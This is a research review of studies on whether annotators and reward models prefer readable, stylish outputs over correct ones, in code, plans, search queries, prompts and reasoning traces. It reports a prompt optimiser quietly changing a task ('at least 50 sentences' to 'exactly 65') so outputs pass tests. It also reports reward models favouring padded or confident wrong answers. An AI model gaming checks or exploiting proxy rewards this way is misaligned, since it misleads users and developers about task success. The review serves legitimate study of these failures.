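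People don't predict one another's choices perfectly either. The majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original programmer's choice on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs, so a single pair changes it by more than three percentage points.

The researchers listed qualities that might influence the choices, such as clarity and error handling. They used a language model to mark which program in each pair had more of each quality, and a regression to estimate how strongly each one influenced the judges and the programmers. In code completion, the judges gave more weight than the programmers to "functional and logical alignment" and less to "explicitness and clarity". They also gave less weight to clarity in editing. In chat, however, the judges favoured longer explanations and the programmers shorter ones. Some participants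 in the study by Mozannar and colleagues likewise asked for code without explanations, so programmers who value clear code don't necessarily want more text around it.

These results show that programmers value readability, but not that they choose it over correctness. The regression compares programmers with the judges, so a programmer could care a great deal about whether code works and still give it less weight than a judge does. The "functional and logical alignment" scores are a language model's judgments, not test results.

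An example from the paper shows how much that opinion can differ from a test result. The task is to work out, for each day, how long a share price has stayed at or below that day's level. One program sets the first day's answer separately, and the other handles every day in one loop. The programmer chose the first program, while five of the eight judges with consistent answers chose the second. The language model marked the first program as clearer but less functionally aligned because it treats the first day as a special case, which is a criticism of the program's structure and doesn't show that it gives a wrong answer.

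Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things the judges can't see, such as a team's conventions. A programmer who maintains the code has good reason to care about its clarity, and a developer may want to reward clear code for the same reason.

### Readable failures against working code that is hard to read

None of these five studies deliberately had people choose between a readable program that fails and a correct program that is hard to read. The table shows how close each study came to this comparison.

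| Study | Did people choose between two programs? | Comparison with tests | Treatment of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | For each correctness pair | Varied comments, but only for automated judges |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Yes | Only between rankings of models | Not varied |
| *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* | No, they rated its value | Yes | Not varied |
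| Mozannar and colleagues | No, they accepted or copied code | For finished tasks | Not varied |
| Mittal and colleagues | Yes | None | Scored by a language model |

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because people there judged one program at a time.

Readability can explain at most 38 wrong choices in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it could still have a large effect when the failing program is easier to read than the correct one. The size of that effect depends on how many such pairs there were. If all 660 pairs were like this, people chose the failing program 5.7% of the time. If only 100 were, and all 38 errors fell among them, the rate was 38%. Researchers could find out by having other programmers rate the readability of the 1,320 programs without knowing which ones had passed. If the tests are sound, they could then check whether the errors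 and the undecided pairs cluster where the failing program was easier to read.

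## Does the same gap appear in plans, search queries, prompts and reasoning traces?

Experienced programmers seldom preferred a failing program to a working one, but people seem much worse at choosing between plans. When researchers recorded which of two plans people preferred and then measured which one helped more, the majority had picked the more helpful plan barely more often than chance. The evidence for search queries, prompts and reasoning traces is less direct. Researchers have found some that read badly and work well, but they didn't ask people to choose between those and more readable ones.

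### Choosing a plan, then following one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer questions using step-by-step plans. The 300 questions were maths word problems and trivia questions that require several facts. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans that didn't reveal any of the answers.

Participants first looked at both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. A website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed its steps one at a time. They had a calculator for maths, a Wikipedia search for trivia, and three minutes per question. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

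Participants earned course credit or a dollar a question, and the 12 best performers each got another $50. They had a good reason to follow the plans carefully but less reason to choose carefully between them, since the choice didn't affect which plan they got. Many annotators also have less reason to choose carefully, because they never have to use the output they pick.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. A plan might therefore look good only because stronger participants happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time. Here, each combination of a question and a plan is one item. Apart from some rescaling, the chance that a person's first answer is right is

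`P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))`

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the item, and γ is how sharply the item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. A second equation covers the time people took over correct answers, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. Since both plans belong to the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is the more helpful plan.

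Suppose γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B has a difficulty of −0.5. If the people who follow plan A have a skill of 1.5 and those who follow plan B have a skill of −0.5, 73% answer correctly with plan A and 50% with plan B. Plan A has the better average, but a person with a skill of 0.5 would have a 50% chance of success with plan A and a 73% chance with plan B. In practice, the researchers reached the same conclusions when they used simple averages without this correction.

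### How often people picked the more helpful plan

The table shows how often each way of choosing between the two plans picked the one that helped participants more. A tie counts as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who or what chose the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, from reading both plans | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, from its own results with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
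| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

The majority preferred the less helpful plan for 129 of the 300 questions. If the questions were half maths and half trivia, the percentages imply that it preferred the more helpful plan for 152 and was tied on 19. By chance alone, 281 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 152 to 129 nearly one time in five.

The majority was therefore wrong on 43% of plans, compared with 5.7% of programs in the study by Liu and colleagues. But these are different kinds of mistake, because a program that fails its tests is wrong for everyone, while the less helpful of two plans may still lead most people to the right answer.

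Measurement error probably explains some of the disagreement. On average, only about seven people followed each plan, so chance must have decided which plan counted as more helpful in some pairs. These errors pull every score in the table towards 50%, and would lower even the score of someone who always knew which plan was better. Balepur and colleagues point out that the plans counted as better had clearly higher accuracy and shorter times, but they sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even if both plans in every pair were equally good. They could estimate the highest achievable score by splitting the participants into two groups and checking how often both groups did better with the same plan.

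Another of their analyses avoids this problem. Because the website assigned plans at random, participants sometimes got the plan they had picked and sometimes the other one. If they could tell which plan would help them, they should have done better with their own choice, but the researchers rarely found a difference in accuracy or speed. This is also evidence against the idea that people disagree about plans because each knows what suits them. Most pairs may have been fairly close in quality, though, so the result doesn't show that people choose badly when one plan is far better.

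These participants knew what "better" meant because they were asked to predict accuracy and speed, whereas Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use their own criteria. When these participants picked the less helpful plan, they most likely predicted wrongly, and seeing the results should have changed their minds.

### Shorter plans, but not simpler sentences

Balepur and colleagues used a regression with five text features to find out what attracted people to a plan. Participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In maths they also liked plans that repeated the same words, perhaps because a list such as "find x, find y" looks orderly. In trivia they liked plans that reused words from the question.

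The fifth feature, the Flesch reading-ease score, had no measurable link with preference in either subject. The score is higher when sentences are shorter and words have fewer syllables. The claim that people prefer readable plans therefore needs qualifying. A short plan is more readable in the sense that it takes less time to read, but participants showed no measurable preference for shorter sentences or words. The Flesch score also ignores layout and the order of ideas, so it can't show whether people prefer a plan whose steps are easy to follow.

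All five features together, including brevity, explained only about 12% of the variation in human preference for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained much more of the variation in the choices of GPT-4o and the reward models (37% and 58%), which favoured trivia plans with more steps.

Choosing the shorter plan made some sense in trivia, where shorter plans did help people more, although the features predicted only about 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Trivia plans that scored as harder to read also helped slightly more, possibly because they were more specific. In maths, none of the features predicted which plan would help.

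In trivia, all six reward models matched participants' preferences (60 to 66% of the time) more often than they picked the helpful plan. In maths, this was true of only two.

### What people couldn't see in a plan

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which the majority had preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the preferred plans had faults that nobody could have seen in the text. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The preferred plan was to find the country with a single search, but when one participant tried this, the search engine returned an irrelevant page about a cricket competition. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.

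In another case, the preferred plan's wording misled some participants. The question asked for the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, and participants preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". The first phrase may sound more engaging, but five people typed it into the search engine and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which wasn't the answer. Two thirds of those who followed the preferred plan answered correctly, while everyone who followed the other plan did.

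People also seem to trust familiar methods. One maths problem asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each. Most participants preferred the plan that used the season's total. It subtracted 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers, divided the remaining 135 by three to get 45 three-pointers, and then divided by 15 to get three a game. The other plan started with her average of 23 points a game, subtracted 14 for free throws and two-pointers, and divided the remaining nine by three. Only 30% answered correctly with the first plan, while everyone did with the second, perhaps because the numbers were smaller.

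In one pair of maths plans, the first was a neat list of calculations that led to a wrong answer. The second led to the right answer but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round it. Every participant who compared the two chose the first. This comes close to what the programming studies lacked, a test of whether people choose a tidy output that fails over a clumsier one that works. However, it is only one pair, and the researchers are guessing that the extra step put people off.

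The researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and by GPT-4o to follow some of the least helpful plans. In most of them, the plan's steps were correct, but the person or model carried them out badly. An expert who checked these plans for errors would have approved many of them. An annotator predicting whether a plan will help has to judge what its users are likely to get wrong, which is harder than finding a mistake in the text.

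### Why a clear search query can find the wrong page

A search query only has to make a search engine return the right document, so its grammar matters little. If a chatbot user asks "Did she do well?", the question is of little use as a query, so many systems first rewrite it to include the missing context, such as who "she" is.

The best wording depends on the search engine. An older method called BM25 matches the words in the query against each document, giving more weight to rare words. It ignores word order, and a synonym that doesn't appear in the document adds nothing. For the Auckland Aces question, BM25 might do better with "Auckland Aces cricket sport origin country England" than with a well-formed sentence, because each extra keyword is another chance to match the right page. Newer "dense" search engines turn the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their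 meaning, then look for the closest match. They may do better with the sentence.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Conversational Search*, found an early sign that people's rewrites of search queries were not always the best. They compared rewrites by people and by ChatGPT on QReCC, a set of conversations with 54 million passages to search. A query scores 100 points if the top result is relevant, 50 if the first relevant passage comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on. With BM25 keyword search, the human rewrites averaged 39.8 points and ChatGPT's best rewrites 49.4. With a dense search engine, the scores were much closer, at 43.2 and 45.0.

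The human writers only had to make each question understandable on its own, while the researchers told ChatGPT to add as much relevant information as possible. In the largest part of the collection, ChatGPT's rewrites were about twice as long as the human ones. In a smaller part, where the questions needed less rewriting and were often obscure, the human rewrites did better with both search engines.

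More recently, in *When should I search more*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write queries by rewarding it based on the search results. With BM25, the model learned to write a single query that listed the relevant keywords. With a dense search engine called ANCE, it tended to write several queries that looked like ordinary questions or statements. Queries written for one search engine worked much worse on the other.

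The researchers compared this model with DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model that they prompted to rewrite questions but did not train for the task. The table shows recall at ten, the share of the relevant material that appeared in the first ten results. TopiOCQA's questions come from conversations, and HotpotQA's require information from two documents.

| Questions and search engine | Original question | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Trained model |
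|---|---|---|---|
| TopiOCQA, BM25 | Not reported | 36.7% | 62.6% |
| TopiOCQA, ANCE | Not reported | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 88.9% | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| HotpotQA, ANCE | 74.8% | 82.5% | 85.8% |

On HotpotQA with BM25, DeepSeek's rewrites did worse than the original questions. On TopiOCQA, DeepSeek's disadvantage was almost three times as large with BM25 as with ANCE. Wen, Deng and colleagues suggest that a model following ordinary instructions has no information about which wording suits a particular search engine, and that some queries with "poorer readability" work better with BM25.

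The paper calls rewrites by DeepSeek and by people "human-preferred" because such rewrites generally look good to people, but nobody voted on them. It also didn't measure readability. The trained model had been trained on thousands of questions from the same collections as the test questions, so its advantage reflects practice on similar questions as well as style.

Readability and effectiveness don't always conflict. The queries that worked best with ANCE resembled ordinary language. But on TopiOCQA with ANCE, an earlier system called ConvSearch-R1 reached 72.0%, ahead of the newer trained model's 65.6%, by writing much longer text. It averaged 354 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, including its reasoning, compared with 28 for the newer model. Most people would find the newer model's queries easier to read, even though they retrieved less.

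An annotator can tell by reading a rewritten search query whether it keeps the meaning of the original question, but not which of two faithful rewrites will retrieve the right page.

### Gibberish that works as a prompt

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Developers can write one by hand or use a program to search for wording that gives better results. Some of these programs change a few tokens at a time, keeping the changes that make the desired answer more probable. The result is often a string of word fragments that works well but makes no sense to a reader.

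*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt can be made more readable with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers used GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. It got 66.5% right without an added prompt and 87.6% with a string of fragments that began with "Compl disgusting". When the researchers made the search for prompts favour fluent text as well, it found the phrase `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which scored 87.5%.

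They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low for text that a language model can easily predict. Perplexity was 13 for the Kubrick phrase and over a million for the string of fragments. In tests with longer prompts, adding the fluency requirement slightly improved accuracy on film reviews and raised it from 75% to 86% on product reviews.

But the Kubrick phrase, though readable, doesn't look like an instruction, and nothing in it suggests that it would help a model classify reviews. Some of the other effective prompts contained negative words such as "disappointing", and Shi and colleagues suspect that these words offset the model's tendency to label reviews positive. An annotator asked to pick a good prompt would probably reject them all in favour of a clear instruction, and couldn't tell from the text how much accuracy would be lost.

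Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BAYESPROMPT*, offer an explanation for the gibberish. They studied a search that starts with an answer, a, and looks for a question, q, that makes the model likely to give it. A search that maximises only P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question, has no reason to prefer a sentence to a meaningless string. They therefore also took account of P(q), the probability of the question itself:

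`P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)`

For example, the answer might have a probability of 0.9 after a meaningless string and 0.6 after a sensible question, so the first search would choose the string. If the model assigns the question a probability a billion times higher than the string's as text, the second search will strongly favour the question.

The researchers tested this on 371 questions with a one-billion-parameter model. Their program repeatedly replaced, added or removed tokens, and usually kept changes that increased the product of the two probabilities. The resulting questions were far more fluent than those from the other methods. They made the answers slightly less probable than the original human-written questions did, while the unrestricted search often made the answers much more probable. Requiring readable questions therefore made the search less effective at raising the probability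 of a particular answer.

An AI judge picked the new method's question as the most plausible of four in 329 of the 371 cases, but the researchers didn't ask people to judge the questions. Some of the questions were still odd, such as "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". The experiment also measured how strongly each question led to one chosen answer, which is different from how well a prompt performs on a range of tasks.

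### Readable prompts in everyday use

Developers today usually have a language model improve their prompts. The resulting prompts are written in ordinary sentences, but they can be hard to use because they become long and repetitive. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compared its method with TextGrad, an existing one, on 148 difficult instruction-following tasks. A task counted as solved if the model passed all 20 trial runs.

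| Method | Length compared with the original prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO with minimal changes | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

The difference between the first two methods is well within the margin of error, so the much shorter prompts worked about as well. The third method, which told the model to change the original as little as possible, solved fewer tasks. Even this drop is uncertain, because each method's margin of error is about six or seven percentage points, but it may mean that some of the extra text was useful.

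Sixteen people rated prompts from ten of the tasks for readability, how well they specified the task, and how easy they would be to maintain. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 points out of six, and TextGrad's averaged 2.60. All the raters worked at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, and they often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not choose between prompts that worked and prompts that failed.

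Readable prompts are useful because developers need to understand and update them. A short prompt may also make it easier to notice that the optimiser has changed the task. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65, which made the model more likely to pass the test but wasn't what the user had asked for. An AI judge found such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so these rates are approximate.

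PrefPO relies on preferences from a language model rather than people. The model compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts. It therefore can't favor a prompt for being well written, but it can favor an output for that reason.

### Reasoning traces that people find hard to follow

Many models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers can use traces from a large model to train a smaller one. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati studied whether the traces people find easiest to understand are also the best for training.

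The researchers used questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was employed at a university from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The researchers trained four models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on the correct answers and one of four kinds of trace. The first kind came directly from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second kind, which summarized R1's traces, and the third, which explained them. A simple program generated the fourth kind, which named the relevant time relation and the fact needed to answer.

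Training on R1's original traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The traces written by the simple program were correct by design, but training on them gave some of the worst results.

The researchers then recruited 100 people and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace, and each person rated five examples from 1 to 5. R1's traces received the lowest ratings for clarity and the highest for mental demand.

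| Kind of trace | Easy to follow each step | Consistent with the facts | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Written by a simple program | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

A developer who had used these ratings to choose training material would have picked the traces from the simple program and probably ended up with a less accurate model. The raters judged how easy the traces were to follow and weren't asked which would be best for training, so their ratings weren't mistaken. Each rater also saw only one kind of trace, so they gave ratings rather than preference labels. Each person rated five examples, all from one narrow set of questions, so the ratings may not apply to traces about programming or mathematics.

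It's also unclear whether being hard to read had anything to do with the success of R1's traces. Summarising a trace removes information as well as clutter, and the smaller models may have learned from that information. Bhambri and colleagues could test this by rewriting R1's traces more clearly while keeping every step and roughly the same length. The experiment they ran doesn't measure the "legibility tax", the accuracy a model can lose when developers train it to write solutions people can check.

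Even when a trace is easy to check, checking it may not tell an annotator much about the answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati also trained small models on deliberately wrong traces followed by correct answers. This didn't consistently make the models' answers less accurate. In models trained on correct traces, a correct trace led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems. So an annotator who checks every step and finds no mistakes may still approve a wrong answer.

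## What do such labels do to a reward model?

An annotator may approve a faulty answer by accident or because it reads well. When a developer fits a reward model to thousands of labels, accidental errors unrelated to the outputs (random label noise) tend to cancel out. But errors that correlate with a feature such as tidiness (systematic label error) don't cancel out, and collecting more labels only reinforces them in the reward model.

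### Slips and biases

Suppose an annotator chooses the better of two outputs with probability p, and a slip such as a misclick reverses the label with probability e. The better output gets the label if the annotator chooses it and doesn't slip, or chooses the other one and does:

`(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e`

As long as e is below one half, slips bring the vote closer to a tie, but a p above 50% stays above 50%, so the better output remains ahead.

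Now suppose annotators give correctness a weight of a and readability a weight of b, and have to choose between an output that works and one that reads better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the working output wins with probability

`1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))`

which falls below 50% once b exceeds a. The table compares annotators who care only about correctness but slip 20% of the time with annotators who never slip but care more about readability.

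| | Slips (a = 1, b = 0, e = 20%) | Readability bias (a = 1, b = 1.5, e = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator picks the working output | 64% | 38% |
| A majority of five does | 75% | 28% |
| A majority of 101 does | 99.8% | Under 1% |
| Two annotators agree with each other | 54% | 53% |
| Working output's lead in a reward model fitted to many such labels | +0.57 points | −0.5 points |

Collecting more labels corrects for annotators' random mistakes, but it also reinforces any bias they share toward readable answers. A developer couldn't tell which problem the labels have by measuring how often annotators agree, because annotators who make random mistakes and annotators who share the bias agree almost equally often.

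The weight a applies only to correctness that annotators can see, so it is effectively zero when nobody notices a bug. Real annotators also differ in their weights, so a real majority would be less predictable than the table suggests.

Labels biased toward readability can have higher overall accuracy than labels with random errors. Suppose the working output is also the more readable one in 90% of pairs. The biased annotators label 92% of those pairs correctly, because correctness and readability both favor the same output, and 38% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 87%. The annotators who make random mistakes get 64%. A developer who compared the two sets by overall accuracy would choose the biased one.

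### When the readable output is usually correct

A reward model can learn to favor readability even when the annotators care only about correctness. The table shows three sets of weights the model might learn.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on readability | Chance of choosing the working output when it reads better | Chance when it reads worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 38% |
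| 0 | 2.5 | 92% | 8% |

If the working output reads better in every training pair, all three sets fit the labels equally well, and more pairs of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Training may then favor whichever feature is easier to detect. For a reward model, that is probably layout or length, since finding a bug takes some reasoning.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it with a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The player must collect a coin that is always on the right, so a program trained on the game may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

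A few exceptions in the data may not be enough to reveal that a reward model has learned readability instead of correctness. Suppose the working output reads worse in 5% of pairs, and annotators ignore readability. A reward model that scores only correctness would match 92% of the labels, and one that scores only readability would match 88%. Accuracy on real preference data usually reaches at most 60 to 75%, so the readability model would probably look excellent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found this pattern in three benchmark tasks, where learned rewards had high test accuracy but gave poor results when a policy optimised them, even with large amounts of preference data.

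To learn which feature matters, the reward model needs correctly labeled pairs in which the readable output fails. Annotators are most likely to mislabel these pairs.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested random noise by flipping a share of the labels in four public preference datasets before training reward models, using base models of 350 million to seven billion parameters. Accuracy held up until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. As they flipped more, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but didn't reverse, as the formula for slips predicts.

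With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so a reward model that kept 79% of its best accuracy, falling from 70% to 55%, would lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would be much more reassuring, since the model would still score 66.5%.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu also measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one, on average. Wu used HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 labelled pairs of chatbot responses published by Anthropic. Halving the margin took flipping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion.

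Accuracy fell much less than the margin because it ignores the size of the leads. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%, when the margin had more than halved. If a reward model reproduced the flipped votes exactly, every lead would halve once 25% of the labels were flipped. Gemma's margin had not halved at that point, so the formula is only a rough guide to how a trained model behaves.

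Random noise may also make a reward model rely more on length. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 in the original reward model and rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, reached 0.39. Wu's main text compares this 0.39 with the original 0.16, which overstates the increase because the two measures are different. Still, training on pure noise should not make a reward model order responses by length, and this one partly did.

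The effect also depended on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs in the opposite order from the original model. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins reversed the order of only 23%. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs.

Neither study flipped labels according to readability, so we can infer little about a bias towards tidy outputs from the reward models' tolerance of 30% wrong labels. A direct test would label pairs of programs by running them, then flip only labels where the failing program is easier to read. Comparing the result with the same number of random flips would show how much more damage the bias does. Both studies also measured accuracy against unflipped labels. A developer whose test and training labels come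 from the same annotators wouldn't see even the small drop in accuracy.

### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

Wu also ran a choice-blindness experiment in which 50 crowdworkers each chose between two chatbot responses in each of 20 trials. After some of the choices, the website showed the selected response and asked for a written justification. In four trials, it showed the rejected response instead and described it as the person's choice.

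People pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never did. One person had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The website then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The written justifications suggest that some people remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the justification matched the response they had originally chosen. In 21% it matched the swapped response, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. They could no longer see both responses side by side, so some may have noticed something odd and assumed the website had made a mistake.

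Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators' preferences are unstable, and it also makes their explanations hard to trust. But the 91% of swaps that went unreported isn't an estimate of wrong labels, because in ordinary labelling the software records the first click and nobody swaps the responses afterwards. A more relevant figure is the participants' agreement with HH-RLHF's existing labels, which was only 56.1%. Many of those pairs were probably close, and the study doesn't show whether readability decided them.

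Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. When Wu instead described a model's choice correctly and urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### Do reward models favour style over correctness?

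Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test that puts style and correctness in conflict. For about 1,300 requests, they collected a correct and an incorrect response, mostly written by GPT-4o. They checked the code with unit tests and the maths against known answers. They then used GPT-4o to help produce a short version of each response, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

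An "easy" pair has a correct response in a more elaborate style and a wrong one in a plainer style. In a "normal" pair the styles match, and in a "hard" pair the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that judges substance should do well on all three, while one that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

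The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of easy pairs right, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard ones. On hard pairs it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so picking the response with the lower score would have worked better. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the three overall figures into score differences of about 2.1, 1.1 and −0.1, which is roughly what a model would produce if it gave style and correctness equal weight.

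In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to one that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66. The error had lowered the score by only 0.01, so a little padding put the wrong description ahead of the correct one.

RM-Bench's hard pairs nearly give reward models the comparison that the studies of programmers lacked. But its elaborate responses are longer, which doesn't always make them more readable. GPT-4o also made the short versions by summarising the detailed ones, so a reward model may sometimes have scored a correct response lower because it left out the explanation.

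In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how length and confident wording affect five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When one of two wrong answers was hedged this way, every model significantly preferred the direct one, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive text.

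The results for length were more mixed. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems, averaging 184 words, with correct answers that were either short (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An older reward model did no better than chance when the two answers were about the same length, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models marked down the padded version, sometimes ranking it below a concise wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

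### How much of the bias comes from the labels?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) directly compared reward models with human judges. They used GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then ran the same pairs through four reward models, all trained on one collection of preference data.

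The reward models preferred lists about as much as people did. In the training data, when only one of two responses was structured as a list, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models chose differently from the majority of people on over half of the jargon pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

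A reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its labels toward a stylistic feature into a much stronger preference for it, perhaps because the feature is easy to detect and usually accompanies something people do value. Developers therefore can't infer what annotators like from a reward model's style bias. They would have to test the annotators separately, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar gap. One test used votes from a public chatbot comparison site, limited to pairs in which style favored one response and the human vote favored the other. Five reward models agreed with the human vote on only 20 to 51% of these pairs. The same models scored between 45 and 60% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. These RM-Bench scores don't show that reward models have improved since 2024, because *BiasReducer* and the original RM-Bench paper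 report different scores for the same models. RM-Mistral-7B, for example, scored 34.9% in the original paper and 44.6% in *BiasReducer*, perhaps because the two papers average the results differently.

### Removing a known bias

One remedy is to add training pairs that make style a weaker predictor of which response wins. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on these new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, where the models had already mostly agreed with people. The response with the feature loses in every added pair, so a reward model can learn to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it.

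Other methods keep the training data unchanged and adjust the reward model after training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five surface features, including length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. BiasReducer changes only the final layer. For example, it finds the pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with length and reduces that pattern's influence on the score. After the correction, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. On the votes that conflicted with style, it rose from about 33% to 51%, which is little better than guessing.

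BiasReducer limits each change so that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels doesn't fall too far. This safeguard is sensible if the labels are right, but if the annotators preferred readable failures, removing the bias would reduce agreement with their labels, and the safeguard would limit the correction. Fein and colleagues also found that simple edits of this kind work for length and hedging but not for flattery, which doesn't correspond to one clear pattern inside the model.

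### Correcting labels with a trusted sample

A developer who doesn't know which features cause the errors can instead compare the cheap labels with a smaller set of trusted ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed this approach in February 2026 for training sets that contain many labels from AI judges and a few from people. They use the pairs that have both labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort the training loss, then subtract the distortion:

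`corrected loss = loss on the AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)`

The average is weighted because people and the AI may have judged responses from different models. Responses that are rare in the human sample but common in the AI sample count for more.

The method needs fewer human labels when the AI judge is usually right. If the judge disagrees with the human labels on 10% of pairs, the part of the error bound that depends on the human sample is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no AI judge.

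This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The human labels represent the truth.
- Human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model being trained is flexible enough to represent the true reward.
- The models under consideration aren't unlimited in complexity. The error bound grows with complexity, so for a model with billions of parameters it is probably too loose to give a useful number.
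- The human sample covers every kind of response that matters, so that no weight becomes extremely large.
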